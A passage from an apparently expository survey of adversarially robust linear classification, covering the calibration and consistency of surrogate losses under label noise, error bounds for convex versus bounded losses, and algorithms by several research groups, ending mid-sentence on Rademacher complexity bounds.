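All 50 training examples end up about 50 from the boundary in Euclidean distance. Fresh examples with correct labels are about 13 away on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so an ℓ2 budget of 1 causes almost no extra errors. A budget of 20 would make the classifier misclassify nearly every fresh example but none of the training examples, so robustness on the training set is a poor guide to robustness on new data here.

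The same classifier is weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. The noise it has memorized increases the sum of its absolute weights, so a perturbation budget of about 0.05 reduces the average margin on fresh data to zero. A classifier built from the true mean would withstand budgets up to nearly 0.1.

Chen and colleagues test the theory with 50 training examples, 10% wrong labels and Gaussian noise. Training error reaches zero in every setting. When ‖μ‖₂ grows like d^0.3 or d^0.4, clean and robust error fall steadily toward 10% as features are added. When it grows like d^0.2, below the theorem's threshold, both errors fall at first and then rise. The attacks are weak, with budgets of 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.01 for ℓ∞. The ℓ2 attack shifts the margin on a new example by only a tenth of the margin's standard deviation, so the experiments are better evidence for the predicted effect of dimension than for robustness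 to strong attacks.

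## Noisy labels and the limits of convex losses

With enough features, a classifier can fit every label in a finite sample, including the wrong ones. But when data is unlimited, the same input can appear with either label, so no classifier is always right. The best achievable robust error may then be well above zero, and minimizing a convex surrogate does not always reach it.

### An input whose label is a fair coin

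Suppose an input x has Euclidean length 0.6 and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker can move x by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.2, and the weight vector w has length 1. By rotating w, the learner can give x any score s = w·x between −0.6 and 0.6. At a score of 0, the attacker can cause an error whichever label x has, so the robust error at x is 1. At any score above 0.2, the attacker can't change the prediction, which is right half the time, so the robust error is 1/2.

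The surrogate loss at x is the average over the two labels, whose robust margins are s − 0.2 and −s − 0.2. The ρ-margin loss in the table is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ.

| Measure at x | Score 0 | Score 0.6 | Lower at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Linear | 0.200 | 0.200 | tie |
| Hinge | 1.200 | 1.200 | tie |
| Logistic | 0.798 | 0.842 | 0 |
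| Exponential | 1.221 | 1.448 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.600 | 0.600 | tie |
| Sigmoid | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.6 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.6 |

No convex loss can prefer the safe score. By Jensen's inequality,

½φ(s − ε) + ½φ(−s − ε) ≥ φ(−ε),

and the right-hand side is the value at s = 0.

A surrogate loss is calibrated for robust error if, at each individual input and for every probability of the label +1, driving the loss to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. A tie is enough to break calibration, because the loss can then be at its minimum while the robust error is 1. Consistency is the same requirement applied to averages over the whole population.

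### The theorem and its correction

Bao and colleagues prove that, for an ℓ2 attack and inputs of length at most 1, no convex loss is calibrated for robust error over linear classifiers with weights of length 1. Their proof is the coin argument, in which φ(s) + φ(−s) is convex and symmetric around zero, so it is smallest at s = 0. Including the attack in the loss doesn't help, because it only shifts the loss sideways, which leaves it convex. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves that convex losses fail even under a weaker definition of calibration, in which the required closeness to the minimum can differ from one input to the next.

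The theorem survived a major correction. The original version compared the loss at an input to the lowest loss possible across all inputs, when it should have used the lowest loss possible at that input. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) criticized this and other points in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and Bao and colleagues rewrote their paper. The corrected version withdraws the claim that calibration always implies consistency. It also adds a result for data with little label noise, updates the simulations and tightens the conditions for bounded losses.

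### Which bounded losses are calibrated

The corrected theorem covers losses that are bounded, continuous and never increasing, with a further condition on their shape that the ramp and sigmoid losses satisfy. Such a loss is calibrated exactly when

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(t) + φ(−t) for every t above ε and up to 1.

When both labels are equally likely, a score that the attacker can only just flip must have a higher expected loss than any score the attacker cannot flip.

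The original version required this only for t = 1. A ramp loss shifted right by 0.2 meets that condition at a budget of 0.2, since the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 1.1. But at t = 0.6 both sides are 1.2, which is the tie in the table. An input of length 0.6 can't have a score of 1, so the t = 1 comparison doesn't apply to it.

Without a shift, the ramp and sigmoid losses both satisfy φ(t) + φ(−t) = 1 for every t. When both labels are equally likely, the expected loss is therefore the same for every score, so neither loss is calibrated. Shifting either loss to the right increases the loss on small scores. Bao and colleagues find that any positive shift makes the sigmoid loss calibrated, while the ramp loss needs a shift between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

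Adversarial training produces a shift of exactly ε when w has length 1. This shift is always enough for the sigmoid loss, but it is enough for the ramp loss only when ε is above 0.5.

| Loss | Calibrated without a shift | Calibrated with the attack inside |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss | no | no |
| Ramp | no | if ε > 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | no | yes |
| Clipped square: 1 for m ≤ 0, then (1 − m)², then 0 from m = 1 | yes | yes |
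| ρ-margin | if ρ > ε | yes |

The last two losses do better because they are already at their maximum when the margin is zero. The result for the ρ-margin loss is from Awasthi and colleagues.

### What the simulations show

Bao and colleagues illustrate their theory with two Gaussian clouds in the plane, one for each class. They relabel a strip of positive examples next to the midline as negative. A boundary on the far side of the strip fits the new labels, but it runs close to many ordinary positive examples. In their figure, the best classifier under a shifted hinge loss has lower clean error than the best one under a shifted ramp loss, but 10.4% of the points are within 0.1 of its boundary, compared with 1.2% for the ramp loss. Points that close to the boundary are vulnerable to an attack of size 0.1.

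They also run gradient descent on 500 training points from this distribution, and on 500 from a similar pair of clouds without relabeling. With the ramp and sigmoid losses, the robust error approaches its minimum on both datasets. With the hinge loss, it does so only on the data without relabeling, and with the logistic loss, it does so on neither.

This is weaker evidence for calibration than it seems. The minimum ramp losses listed in the paper imply shifts of about 0.2 and 0.5 for the two datasets, which are too small for calibration at any budget below 0.5. The paper's experiments on pairs of handwritten digits use a shift of 0.5 with a budget of 0.1, which is outside the calibrated range of 0.9 to 1.1. The sigmoid loss is the only calibrated loss of the four tested in those experiments, and it has higher robust error than the hinge loss on seven of the nine digit pairs.

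The logistic loss probably did poorly because of the optimization. On 0s versus 1s, its clean error was 22.8%, while the sigmoid loss reached 0.5% with the same kind of classifier. Since a linear classifier can predict these labels so well, the coin problem can explain little of the logistic loss's error. On the clouds without relabeling, the logistic loss should also find the best direction, because every strictly decreasing loss does so for spherical Gaussian classes of equal size.

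Awasthi and colleagues object to how the paper calculated the lowest possible surrogate risks. The paper used the surrogate risk of the best robust classifier, which assumes that this classifier also minimizes the surrogate risk.

### Massart's noise condition

Convex losses fail when both labels are equally likely, but they can succeed if every label is at least somewhat predictable. Let η be the probability of the label +1 at a given input. Massart's noise condition requires |2η − 1| ≥ ξ at almost every input, for some fixed ξ > 0. With ξ = 0.1, for example, the more likely label must have a probability of at least 55%.

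Bao and colleagues prove that the hinge loss, with any shift β ≥ 0, is then calibrated for every positive ξ. With weights of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1, no margin reaches the flat part of the loss. The average hinge loss at an input is therefore 1 + β − (2η − 1)s, which is linear in the score s. If η is even slightly above 1/2, the loss falls as s increases, so the best score is the largest one available.

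The logistic loss needs more predictable labels because its expected value is lowest at a score of ln(η/(1 − η)). If the likelier label has a probability of 51%, this score is only 0.04, and an attack with budget 0.2 can easily change its sign. Bao and colleagues show that the logistic loss without a shift is calibrated if ξ is above tanh(ε/2), which for this budget means a probability above about 55.0%. Putting the attack inside the loss lowers this threshold slightly, to about 54.5%.

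Many ordinary distributions violate Massart's condition. If the probability of the label +1 changes continuously from near 0 to near 1 across the input space, it must pass through 1/2 somewhere. This happens with two overlapping Gaussian classes, yet minimizing the hinge loss can still find the best classifier for them. The condition therefore isn't necessary for success on a particular distribution.

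### From one input to a whole population

Calibration is defined as if the learner could choose the score for each input freely. A linear classifier has to use the same w for every input, so a good score at one input can force a bad score at another. Awasthi and colleagues use this to show that even calibrated losses can fail over a population. They prove that no continuous loss is consistent for robust error over linear classifiers with weights of length 1, whether or not the loss includes the attack.

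Their counterexample spreads the inputs evenly around a circle of radius 1. In one version, the budget is √2/2, about 0.71, and the labels depend on the angle:

- Between −90° and 90°, every label is +1.
- Between 90° and 180°, the label is −1 with probability 3/4 and +1 with probability 1/4.
- Between 180° and 270°, every label is −1.

With this budget, only inputs within 45° of w or of −w keep their predictions under attack. They make up half the circle, so the robust error is at least 50%. Pointing w at 45° achieves this minimum, because the inputs that keep their predictions are then those between 0° and 90° and between 180° and 270°, and w classifies all of them correctly.

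The other half of the circle, where the labels favor a direction of −45°, also affects the surrogates. In the experiments of Awasthi and colleagues, the shifted hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses all give directions between about 7.4° and 8.1°. The hinge loss acts as a linear loss here and gives the direction of the label-weighted mean, 8.1°. The two calibrated losses do no better than the other two. The damage is small, since the robust error is about 52.6% for all four, and finite error bounds exist for the sigmoid and convex losses under some conditions.

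In the proof by Awasthi and colleagues, the width of the noisy region depends on the budget. Near the best direction, the surrogate risk changes at a rate proportional to φ(−ε) − φ(ε), so this direction can minimize the risk only if φ(−ε) = φ(ε). They conclude that φ would have to be an even function, which can't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

This leaves a gap, because each budget has its own circle and gives the equality at only one value. The ρ-margin loss with the attack inside equals 1 for all clean margins up to ε, so it satisfies the equality at every budget. Minimizing it on the circle above gives the correct angle, 45°.

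A simpler example shows that this loss can fail too. Suppose yx is (0.25, 0) for 60% of the examples and (−1, 0) for the other 40%, with ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. The weights (1, 0) have a robust error of 40%, the lowest possible, but their average loss is 0.94 because the majority's robust margin is only 0.05. The weights (−1, 0) have a lower average loss, 0.6, but a higher robust error, 60%. For a smaller ρ, moving the majority's first coordinate closer to 0.2 causes the same failure.

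Awasthi and colleagues also prove that a calibrated loss is consistent on populations that meet two conditions. Some linear classifier must have the lowest robust error of any classifier, linear or not, and some linear classifier must have the lowest surrogate risk of any classifier. The surrogate risk is measured on clean data, and the weights again have length 1. If the loss includes the attack, their theorem requires the lowest robust error to be zero.

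The second condition is hard to meet. In another of their experiments, the positive examples are on a vertical line segment from (0.109, 0) to about (0.109, 0.994), and the negative examples are on its mirror image through the origin. With a budget of 0.1, the weights (1, 0) have zero robust error, but the shifted hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses give robust errors between 7.6% and 7.8%. A ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 gives zero robust error, because its average is zero only if every clean margin is at least 0.109, and only the weights (1, 0) achieve that.

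### Letting the weights grow

These results assume that the length of w is fixed, but ordinary adversarial training optimizes it. The attack then shifts the loss by ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε, which changes several conclusions.

**Robustly separable populations.** If some linear classifier has zero robust error, convex losses have no consistency problem. Scaling up its weights drives the adversarial hinge, logistic and exponential risks to zero. These risks bound the robust error from above, up to a constant factor, so minimizing them also drives the robust error to zero. In the line-segment example, the weights (1, 0) have a robust margin of 0.009, but scaling them to length 112 raises the margin above 1 and brings the adversarial hinge loss to zero.

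**Noisy populations.** When the scale of w is free, convex losses can fail even if one label is likelier than the other. Suppose again that the budget is 0.2, and that the whole population is a single input of length 0.6. Its label-weighted mean has length |2η − 1| × 0.6. By the collapse result, every convex loss with a negative slope at zero gives w = 0 exactly when this length is at most 0.2, which means the likelier label has a probability of at most 2/3. If that probability is 60%, weights in the direction of this mean have a robust error of 40%, but training gives zero weights.

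The same happens on the circle, where the label-weighted mean has length 0.56, below the budget of 0.71. Adversarial training with any of the convex losses therefore sets all the weights to zero, although a linear classifier could withstand the attack on half the inputs.

The ρ-margin loss is bounded, and it is consistent for linear classifiers on every distribution when the scale of the weights is unrestricted. The loss is never negative and equals 1 whenever the robust margin is zero or less, so the adversarial risk is never below the robust error. As any weight vector w is scaled up without limit, every positive robust margin eventually exceeds ρ, where the loss is 0, while the other examples keep a loss of 1. The risk therefore tends to the robust error of w. This means the lowest possible risk equals the lowest possible robust error, and weights whose risk approaches that value also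 have robust error approaching it.

In the two-group example, the weights (10, 0) have robust margins of 0.5 and −12, so their average loss is 0.4. This is lower than the 0.6 for any weights that favor the minority. Awasthi and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it fixes the length of w at 1.

The ρ-margin loss is hard to minimize. It isn't convex, and it is flat for negative margins, so examples that the attack already defeats contribute nothing to the gradient. An efficient method that always found the minimum would also minimize the robust error, and that problem is computationally hard in general.

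The sigmoid loss loses its calibration when the weights are free. At w = 0, the attack causes no shift and the loss is 1/2. When the label is a fair coin flip, every other w has an average loss above 1/2, so the minimum is at zero weights. Adding a fixed shift τ on top of the attack's raises the loss at w = 0 above 1/2 but leaves the limit for long weights at 1/2, so long weights that protect the input then have a lower loss than zero weights.

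### Results for all classifiers

In another group of results, the learner can choose any measurable function, of any scale, as the score, which covers practically any classifier one could write down. These results use the worst-case loss, as adversarial training does.

Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution in this setting, as Frank (2024) reports in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. For example, if every label is a fair coin flip, a score of zero everywhere minimizes the adversarial risk of a convex loss, but its robust error is 1, while predicting +1 everywhere has a robust error of 1/2.

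Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that this is the only obstacle. A loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when

the lowest value of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) over all scores s is below φ(0).

Convex losses fail the condition because its two sides are equal, and the ordinary ramp and sigmoid losses fail for the same reason. The ρ-margin loss satisfies it, since the left side is 1/2 and φ(0) is 1. A shifted sigmoid loss proposed by Meunier and colleagues also satisfies it.

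**When convex losses work.** The counterexample of Meunier and colleagues is an unusual distribution, so Frank asked on which distributions convex losses fail. The answer depends on whether the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy, meaning that all best robust classifiers are equivalent. To define equivalence, each classifier is described by the region where it predicts +1. Two best robust classifiers are equivalent if every region that contains their overlap and lies within their union is also a best robust classifier. They then differ only where the prediction doesn't affect the robust error.

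Frank proves that a convex loss is consistent for a distribution exactly when this uniqueness holds. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a probability density and that the loss is continuous, never increases and tends to zero as the margin grows. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses meet the conditions on the loss, but the linear loss does not.

For two equally likely Gaussian classes on a line, with equal variances, the best robust classifier isn't always unique. If the budget is less than half the distance between the means, it is unique and convex losses are consistent. At larger budgets, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere both have the lowest robust error, 50%. The regions these two classifiers label +1 have an empty overlap, and their union is the whole line, so the classifiers could be equivalent only if every choice of region gave the same robust error.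 A classifier that keeps switching between +1 and −1 over short intervals has a much higher robust error, so the two aren't equivalent.

Frank also shows that a unique best clean classifier does not guarantee a unique robust one, giving an example where the robust one is not unique at any positive budget. If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, any loss that is consistent without an attack is also consistent under attack. In more than one dimension, there is no general method for checking uniqueness.

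Consistency describes only what happens in the limit. Frank's 2025 paper adds rates, which bound how far the robust error is above its minimum in terms of how far the surrogate risk is above its own. These bounds, too, are for unrestricted classifiers.

The fair-coin failure carries over to linear classifiers because a score of zero everywhere is linear. The equal-variance Gaussian example also carries over, since training a linear classifier with an intercept collapses at the same budget, half the distance between the class means.

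These guarantees do not, in general, carry over to linear classifiers. Suppose the two classes are equally likely and a single feature has mean zero in both, with standard deviation 2 in the positive class and 1 in the negative class. Frank's results show that the best robust classifier is unique at every budget, so convex losses are consistent over all classifiers. With a budget of 0.2, that classifier predicts −1 between about −1.7 and 1.7 and +1 elsewhere, and its robust error is about 40%. The best linear classifier with an intercept predicts +1 on only one side, for instance above 1.7, and its robust error is about 45%. The logistic and exponential losses do not find it, because they give the feature zero weight at every budget when the class means are equal. The resulting classifier makes the same prediction everywhere, so its robust error is at least 50%.

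The guarantee for the shifted sigmoid loss can fail in the same way. Suppose 90% of the inputs are at the origin and the rest have yx = 1. A linear classifier without an intercept always has margin zero at the origin, so with a budget of 0.2 its robust error is at least 90%, which any positive weight achieves. With a fixed shift of 1, the adversarial sigmoid risk is 0.73 at w = 0 and higher for every other weight. Training therefore ends at w = 0, where the robust error is 100%.

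## How far from the best robust error each loss can end

Zou and colleagues bound the robust error after adversarial training in terms of OPT, the lowest robust error of any linear classifier without an intercept on the population. For ℓ2 attacks, their bound is of order √OPT with a convex loss such as the logistic loss, and of order OPT with a bounded, sigmoid-shaped loss. For ℓ∞ attacks, both bounds can grow with the number of features d.

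| Attack | Loss | Bound on robust error | OPT = 1%, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | convex | √OPT | 10% |
| ℓ2 | sigmoid-shaped | OPT | 1% |
| ℓ∞ | convex | d^(1/4) √OPT + d^(1/2) OPT | 200%, so no guarantee |
| ℓ∞ | sigmoid-shaped, worst case | d^(1/4) OPT | 10% |

The formulas leave out constants, and those for convex losses also leave out logarithms. The last column therefore shows only how the bounds scale and shouldn't be read as the expected error.

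The bounds assume that the inputs are spread out, meaning that their density on every two-dimensional projection stays below one constant everywhere and above another near the origin. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do other log-concave distributions (those whose log-density is concave) with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. Under this assumption, the share of inputs within a small Euclidean distance t of the decision boundary is proportional to t.

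This assumption restricts the bounds to weak attacks. An input within ε of the boundary counts as a robust error whatever its label. For standard Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks, a fraction of about 0.8ε of the inputs is that close, so OPT can be as low as 1% only if ε is at most about 0.0125. By comparison, a typical input with 10,000 features has length about 100.

### Where the square root comes from

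Let v be the best robust weights, scaled so that ‖v‖* = 1. The proof bounds the adversarial risk of Lv, where L is a length to choose later. It keeps the earlier convergence guarantee's limits of 1 on the slope of the loss φ and on the size of inputs in the attack norm, and it also needs φ to be nonnegative. The examples fall into three groups, for any b > 0:

- A fraction OPT are robust errors. The loss on each is at most φ(0) + L(1 + ε).
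- Some have yv·x − ε between 0 and b. The loss on each is at most φ(0), and their share is at most the probability that |v·x| ≤ ε + b.
- The rest have a robust margin above Lb, so the loss on each is at most φ(Lb).

With enough data and gradient steps, training finds weights whose risk is nearly as low as that of Lv. The loss is at least φ(0) on each example that is a robust error, so the trained classifier's robust error rate is at most its risk divided by φ(0).

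The square root comes from the choice of L and b. For the logistic loss, the third group's loss is negligible only if L is at least about ln(1/OPT)/b. The first group then contributes about OPT/b, ignoring the logarithm. For ℓ2 attacks, the second group contributes a term of order b plus a term of order ε, and the ε term is at most of order OPT. A smaller b reduces the second group's contribution but increases the first's. The two balance at b = √OPT, where each is about √OPT.

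The square root disappears from the bound if no input lies near the boundary. Suppose |v·x| is at least g for every example, including mislabeled ones, and the budget is g/2. Then choosing b = g/2 leaves the second group empty, and the bound becomes OPT/g, up to constants and logarithms.

The hidden constants can be large. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the attack budget is negligible, and the labels are wrong on exactly the 1% of inputs farthest from the boundary. The lowest logistic risk in the direction of v is then about 0.27, and dividing by φ(0) = 0.69 gives an error guarantee of 39%, compared with 10% in the table. The actual error is only 1%, because the data are symmetric around v and training finds the right direction.

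**The dimension factor.** For convex losses, the factor d^(1/4) comes from the assumption about input size. Under an ℓ∞ attack, ‖v‖₁ = 1, and the proof bounds |v·x| only by 1 on each robust error. This bound can be loose. If v has 10,000 equal weights and the features are independent with unit variance, v·x has a standard deviation of only 0.01. When the inputs have light tails, the average of |v·x| over the robust errors is at most of order ‖v‖₂ ln(1/OPT). If we use this average bound for the first group, ‖v‖₂ cancels out of the balance. With unlimited data, the ℓ∞ bound is then also √OPT up to logarithms, in any dimension.

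The ℓ2 bound needs the same change, and light tails can again replace the length limit. In high dimension, inputs of length at most 1 must fall within a narrow range in some directions, which contradicts the assumption that they are spread out.

### Why a bounded loss does better

With a bounded loss, the first group stops getting more expensive as L grows. Zou and colleagues use a loss with a width σ, applied to the robust margin m of weights with ‖w‖* = 1:

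- e^(−m/σ) when m is positive
- 2 − e^(m/σ) when m is zero or negative.

This loss equals 1 at m = 0 and never exceeds 2, so the robust errors of v contribute at most 2 × OPT to the risk. Shrinking the width σ drives the loss on all other examples to zero, as long weights do for the ρ-margin loss. If the learner could find the global minimum at a small enough σ, its robust error would be at most about 2 × OPT on any distribution.

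Gradient descent may not find that minimum, so Zou and colleagues use a different argument. The slope of their loss is e^(−|m|/σ)/σ, which is negligible when |m| is more than a few times σ, so mislabeled examples far from the boundary barely affect the gradient. With σ = ε and an ℓ2 attack, each step tends to bring w closer to v until the angle between them is of order ε. The remaining angle adds errors of order ε, and OPT is at least of that order.

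The argument requires the clean error of v to be at most of order ε for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, the clean error must be at most of order ε/d and the budget at most of order d^(−3/4). With 10,000 features and constants of 1, the budget can be at most 0.001 and the clean error at most one in ten million. The ℓ∞ guarantee therefore covers almost no label noise, and nearly all of OPT comes from inputs close to the boundary. The guarantee's factor d^(1/4) applies in full when v uses a single feature and disappears when v spreads its weight evenly across the features.

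### Whether the gap is real

Convex losses have a disadvantage, though its size depends on the inputs. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, study error without an attack. Even for Gaussian inputs, they construct a single noise pattern, which flips labels far from the origin, for which every convex loss gives an error of at least order OPT × √ln(1/OPT). For heavier-tailed inputs, the lower bound can come close to √OPT. A sigmoid loss achieves an error of order OPT in all these cases.

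The linear loss shows how this happens. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the correct label is the sign of the first feature. Among examples whose two features have opposite signs, we flip the labels of those with the largest second feature in absolute value, until 1% of all labels are flipped. This moves the label-weighted mean from (0.80, 0) to about (0.78, 0.05), which rotates the classifier by 3.9 degrees. Its error is 2.9%, compared with 1% for the best classifier. With 0.01% of labels flipped the same way, the error is 4.2 times the minimum, so the ratio grows very slowly as fewer labels are flipped.

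With the logistic loss, the error can actually scale as √OPT. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, construct bounded, spread-out inputs on which the exact minimizer of the logistic risk has a clean error of at least √OPT/(60π). A few mislabeled examples far from the boundary keep the weights from growing beyond a length of order 1/√OPT, so the logistic loss still has a noticeable slope on correctly classified examples within about √OPT of the boundary. The construction places extra examples in this band, all of which rotate the classifier in the same direction. However, the lower bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. At OPT = 1%, the bound is only 0.05%.

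Both lower bounds also hold for adversarial training with small enough ℓ2 budgets. In the Gaussian case, the attack replaces one convex loss with another and adds a gradient term parallel to w, which can't cancel the perpendicular term from the noise. In the construction of Ji and colleagues, the minimizer changes continuously with the budget.

Ji and colleagues also show that the logistic loss does better when the density changes smoothly with direction, as it does for Gaussian inputs. Its clean error is then at most of order OPT × ln(1/OPT), with further logarithmic factors for some distributions. This result also limits the robust error under ℓ2 attacks, because an attack can add errors only on inputs within ε of the boundary. These inputs make up a share of order ε, and the lowest robust error is at least of that order. On Gaussian inputs, even ordinary logistic regression therefore comes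 within a logarithmic factor of the best robust error, and the √OPT bound is loose because of how it was proved.

The same shortcut fails for ℓ∞ attacks because the share of inputs the attacker can reach depends on ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. Two classifiers with the same clean error can differ in this share by a factor of up to √d.

None of these upper bounds holds for arbitrary inputs. Ji and colleagues cite a result of Ben-David and colleagues that the logistic minimizer can have an error as high as 1 − OPT.

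### What the bounded loss costs

If the width σ of the sigmoid loss is too small, the few examples that influence the gradient may all be mislabeled, and if σ is too large, the final angle is also too large. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues show that the right width is proportional to OPT, which the learner doesn't know, so their algorithm tries a grid of widths and compares the resulting classifiers on fresh data.

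The starting point matters less under these assumptions than in general. With a suitable width and no attack, every point with a small gradient is provably close to v or −v, so the learner can test each candidate and its opposite. Without assumptions on the inputs, the loss can have bad local minima, as in the earlier example with three points and the ramp loss.

The guarantee also requires a very large amount of data. For ℓ2 attacks, Zou and colleagues prove that a number of steps growing like d/ε⁴ is sufficient, and each step uses a fresh example. With 10,000 features and a budget of 0.01, that is 10¹² examples, ignoring constant factors.

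A convex alternative exists for clean error. Ji and colleagues first run logistic regression to get a roughly correct unit vector. They then minimize the Perceptron loss, max(0, −m), over weights whose product with that vector is at least 1, which rules out the useless solution w = 0. This loss is flat on every correctly classified example, so those examples don't skew the solution as they do with the logistic loss. The final error is at most of order OPT × ln(1/OPT), plus a chosen tolerance, and this bound needs no smoothness assumption.

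**Arbitrary inputs.** Without assumptions on the distribution, matching OPT at the full budget is computationally intractable for ℓp attacks with p ≥ 2, whatever the loss. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relax the goal. For example, they require the learner's error under attacks of size 0.9ε to be at most 1.1 times OPT at budget ε. All inputs have size at most 1 in the attack norm.

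Their algorithm repeatedly adds an example that the current classifier gets wrong and refits. Some of the examples it could add are mislabeled, and each run has only a small chance of avoiding them all. The algorithm therefore makes enough runs for one to succeed and keeps the best classifier. For a fixed p, the running time is 2^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in d and the inverse of the tolerance. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is d^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in the inverse tolerance. With ε = 0.1, d = 10,000 features and hidden constants of 1, 2^(O(1/ε²)) is about 10³⁰ and d^(O(1/ε²)) is about 10⁴⁰⁰.

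Much faster algorithms that output a linear classifier probably don't exist. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi prove that a running time of d^(O(1/ε²)) is essentially optimal for ℓ∞ attacks when the reduction in budget is small enough. Their proof assumes that even approximately solving 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. For ℓ2 attacks, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) already gave nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the running time.

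### Methods that avoid the choice

**Random label noise.** Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, assume that some linear classifier has zero robust error until each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. They don't avoid the choice of loss so much as fit a convex loss to the noise. For weights with ‖w‖* ≤ 1 and a clean margin m, the loss is

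- (1 − λ)(1 − m/ε) when m ≤ ε
- λ(1 − m/ε) when m > ε,

where λ is very slightly above η. With λ = 0 this is a rescaled hinge loss, and random noise makes it penalize confident predictions. Once an input's score passes ε on the correct side, its average loss starts rising again, because its label is sometimes wrong. The extra slope λ cancels this rise. With η = 10% and λ = η, the average loss at an input is 0.90 at a score of zero, 0.54 at ε/2, and 0.18 from ε onward.

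This method runs in polynomial time and achieves a robust error of η, the best possible, plus any chosen tolerance, for every ℓp attack. The guarantee covers attacks of size ε/2, or ε times any fixed constant below 1. It doesn't cover noise that depends on the input, and the learner has to know the noise rate or try several values for it.

**Smoothing the error count.** *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) makes a much weaker assumption, requiring only that the inputs in each class have a probability density. The labels can be arbitrary. The method replaces the robust 0-1 loss with a sigmoid-shaped step of width h, keeps ‖w‖* = 1, and shrinks h as the sample grows, so the loss becomes steeper with more data.

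With n examples and a suitable h, the global minimizer has a robust error within order √(d ln n / n) of OPT. With 10,000 features, reducing this term to 1% takes about two billion examples, again ignoring constants. The method is non-convex, and Dohmatob guarantees only that the optimizer finds a point with zero gradient. In the paper's experiments, that point was always the global minimum. If the hardness results hold, the optimizer can't find the global minimum efficiently in every case, because adding a tiny amount of continuous noise to a hard problem gives it a density without making it much easier.

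*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm for standard Gaussian inputs, arbitrary labels and ℓ2 attacks. The classifier it outputs is generally not linear. The algorithm competes with every classifier for which the share of inputs within distance t of the boundary is at most Kt, for all t. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition with K = 1.

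The algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a) to labels coded as 0 and 1, where a is an extra variable that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed. It minimizes the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|, which is convex in the coefficients of Q. For predictions between 0 and 1, this absolute error equals the chance of a mistake when the learner picks the classification threshold at random. This avoids the usual gap between the surrogate loss and the classification error.

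Robustness comes from a constraint on the slopes of Q. Ideally, Q never changes faster with x than it increases with a. The values Q(x, −ε) and Q(x, ε) then bound the prediction at every point within ε of x, and a second constraint keeps the average distance between these two values small. In practice, the algorithm allows slight violations, smooths the polynomial, and combines several thresholds into one classifier.

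With K = 1, the robust error is at most the lowest clean error in the class plus a term of order ε. The factor on label noise is therefore exactly 1, which none of the polynomial-time guarantees for arbitrary noise achieve. However, the running time is d^(Õ(1/ε²)), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. Lange and Vasilyan had obtained a similar guarantee in 2025 for linear classifiers under somewhat more general inputs.

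| Method | Inputs | Labels | Robust error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | at least ε from the true boundary | each flipped with probability η | η + tolerance, at a budget below ε | polynomial |
| Dohmatob | have a density in each class | arbitrary | OPT + order √(d ln n / n) | no guarantee of reaching the minimum |
| Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi | size at most 1 | arbitrary | 1.1 × OPT + tolerance, at budget 0.9ε | exponential in 1/ε² |
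| Lange and colleagues | standard Gaussian | arbitrary | lowest clean error + order ε | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) |

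## Comparing losses when samples and dimensions grow together

Most of the bounds so far hide constants, so they can't show whether the hinge loss gives a lower robust error than the logistic loss on a sample of realistic size. Uniform bounds and exact limits are two ways to study finite samples more closely. Uniform bounds limit how far the test loss can exceed the training loss for every classifier in a class at once. Exact limits give the error itself, but only for specific data distributions.

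### Uniform bounds

Adversarial training can leave a large gap between training and test performance. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a neural network for CIFAR-10 images with about 96% robust accuracy on its training data and 47% on test data. The paper studies this gap for ℓ∞ attacks using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each training example gets a random sign, and the complexity is the highest correlation between these signs and the values of any function in the class, averaged over all assignments of signs.

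Let C be the complexity of the robust margins that the allowed weights can produce. If the loss has a slope of at most L and values between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − p, every allowed w satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2LC + 3B √(ln(2/p) / (2n)),

where both losses are worst-case losses. Yin and colleagues state their theorem with an extra factor B on the complexity term, which disappears if one first rescales the loss to lie between 0 and 1.

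For a linear classifier, the attack adds at most εD/(2√n) to the complexity, where D is the largest dual norm of any allowed w. The attack lowers every example's margin by the same amount, so the shift's correlation with the random signs depends only on their sum, which is about √n in size. Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound and show that an attack never reduces the complexity.

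The number of features d enters through D:

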